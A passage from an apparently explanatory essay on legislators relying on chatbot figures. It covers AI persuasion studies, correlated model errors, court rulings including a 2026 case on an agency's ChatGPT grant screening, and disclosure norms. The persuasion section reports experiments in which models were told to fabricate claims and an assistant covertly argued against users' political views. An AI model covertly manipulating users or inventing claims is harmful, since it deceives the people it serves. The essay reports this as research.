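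Answers with more claims were more persuasive, but the false claims themselves do not seem to have been the reason. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that makes more claims also apparently gets more of them wrong. A legislator should therefore be suspicious of an answer that supports the 4% with twenty statistics, and prefer one statistic with a source that the legislator has read.

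Listeners are unlikely to notice the errors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than world-class debaters and professional canvassers. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up. Most of the persuasive effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but a legislator may vote before it fades.

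These experiments probably exaggerate how much chatbots influence the public. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people an assistant that covertly argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation, largely because the subject rarely came up. Forty per cent of those assigned to the persuasive assistant never encountered its arguments. A legislator who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage does not have this protection, because the question raises the subject.

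Warning people about bias is a crude remedy, because it can also make them less likely to accept a well-supported answer. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had read that its training data favoured the other party. ChatGPT was arguing for views that most economists share, against people who held a misconception.

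### When everyone asks the same models

Legislatures rely partly on having many members to correct individual mistakes. Suppose 101 members each consult a different adviser, each adviser is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority view will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 members instead get their answer from one model that is also right 60% of the time, the chamber will be unanimous but right only 60% of the time.

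Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. When the errors of *n* forecasts have an average correlation of ρ with one another, averaging the forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors in 100 forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts together provide about as much information as two independent ones. Language models do share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

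AlgorithmWatch suggests that the formula behind President Trump's April 2025 tariffs may have come from a chatbot. Observers worked out the formula and found that several chatbots proposed the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits, though the chatbots also warned that it was simplistic. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove the connection. But an official who had checked one chatbot against another would have found them in agreement, and could easily have mistaken that for a consensus among economists.

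Shared errors are particularly harmful in a debate because they can remove the disagreement that would have exposed them. If a bill's sponsor and its opponent both start from a model's estimate of how many teenagers earn less than $20 an hour, they may argue about the consequences without anyone checking the estimate. A committee would do better to compare the model's answer with evidence produced in a different way, such as payroll records or a budget office's analysis. Its staff could also keep a list of figures that came from models, so members can see when several briefings rely on the same answer.

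### What a court might do later

American courts would rarely strike down a minimum-wage law because legislators had relied on a chatbot. For ordinary economic laws, the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that a legislature's choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Judges demand more evidence when a law restricts a fundamental right. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies did not show that the games caused harm. Relying on an invented study would therefore make a court much more likely to strike down a law of that kind than a wage law.

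Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a US federal agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its decision. An agency that set a wage by regulation and cited only a model's 4% figure would probably fail that test. In Britain, ministers set the minimum wage by regulations, which courts can review, though courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

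In May 2026 a federal court in New York examined in detail how an agency had used a chatbot. In the case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government had terminated more than 1,400 grants for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, officials had pasted descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with yes or no and use fewer than 120 characters.

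The officials had not defined DEI for ChatGPT or read the grant applications, and the court found no evidence that they had meaningfully reviewed the answers. ChatGPT had classified a study of whaling as related to DEI. The words "at all" in the prompt meant that almost any link could justify a yes, and the length limit left little room to express doubt. The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. The judge ruled against the government and wrote that it could not escape liability "by scapegoating ChatGPT", which it had chosen for the job.

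The ruling matters in practice because the court used the chatbot prompts and answers to reconstruct how the government had made its decisions. According to Sidley, the government had at first failed to produce some of that material. An agency now has good reason to assume that a judge will read its prompts. Members of Congress have much less to fear because of their constitutional protection. The ruling does not forbid agencies to use chatbots. The challenge was constitutional, so officials who had carefully sorted the grants by viewpoint themselves might also have lost.

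### How strict a legislature should be

A legislature has good reasons to be less strict than a court about what members may say. Opponents can reply at once, and a later legislature can amend the law. Members also have to vote even when the evidence is poor, since rejecting the wage bill is a decision too. Above all, the person enforcing a rule against unreliable evidence would in many legislatures be a presiding officer from the majority party, who could use the rule to silence the minority.

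But open debate is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The servicing firm in the crane case will lose money if the model's answer goes unchallenged, so it has a strong reason to pay for tests. Nobody in a legislature has a duty to test the 4%, and both parties may leave a wrong figure unchallenged if it suits them. The persuasion experiments suggest that listeners won't notice the error on their own. Legislators also can't fully undo the effects of a vote. Repealing the law would not restore the experience a teenager missed by not getting a first job, and passing it a few years late would not repay workers for the wages they went without. A mistake about the minimum wage can also affect millions of people, not just one company as in the crane case.

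Legislatures should leave members free to speak but expect more of them before they rely on a model. For a passing remark, a member may only need to say that the figure came from a chatbot and that nobody has checked it. For a figure that could decide the vote, the member should publish the prompts and every answer, and let someone who opposes the member's position write some of the prompts. If the figure is a forecast, the member should also give the model's record on similar questions.

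The 4% does not meet that standard as a forecast, because no model has a record of correctly predicting the effects of minimum-wage laws. It might meet it as a calculation. The member could tell the chamber, "If each 1% rise in the minimum wage cuts teenage employment by 0.12%, this bill would cut it by 4%," and name the study behind the 0.12%. If there is no such study, the member should leave the figure out of the speech.
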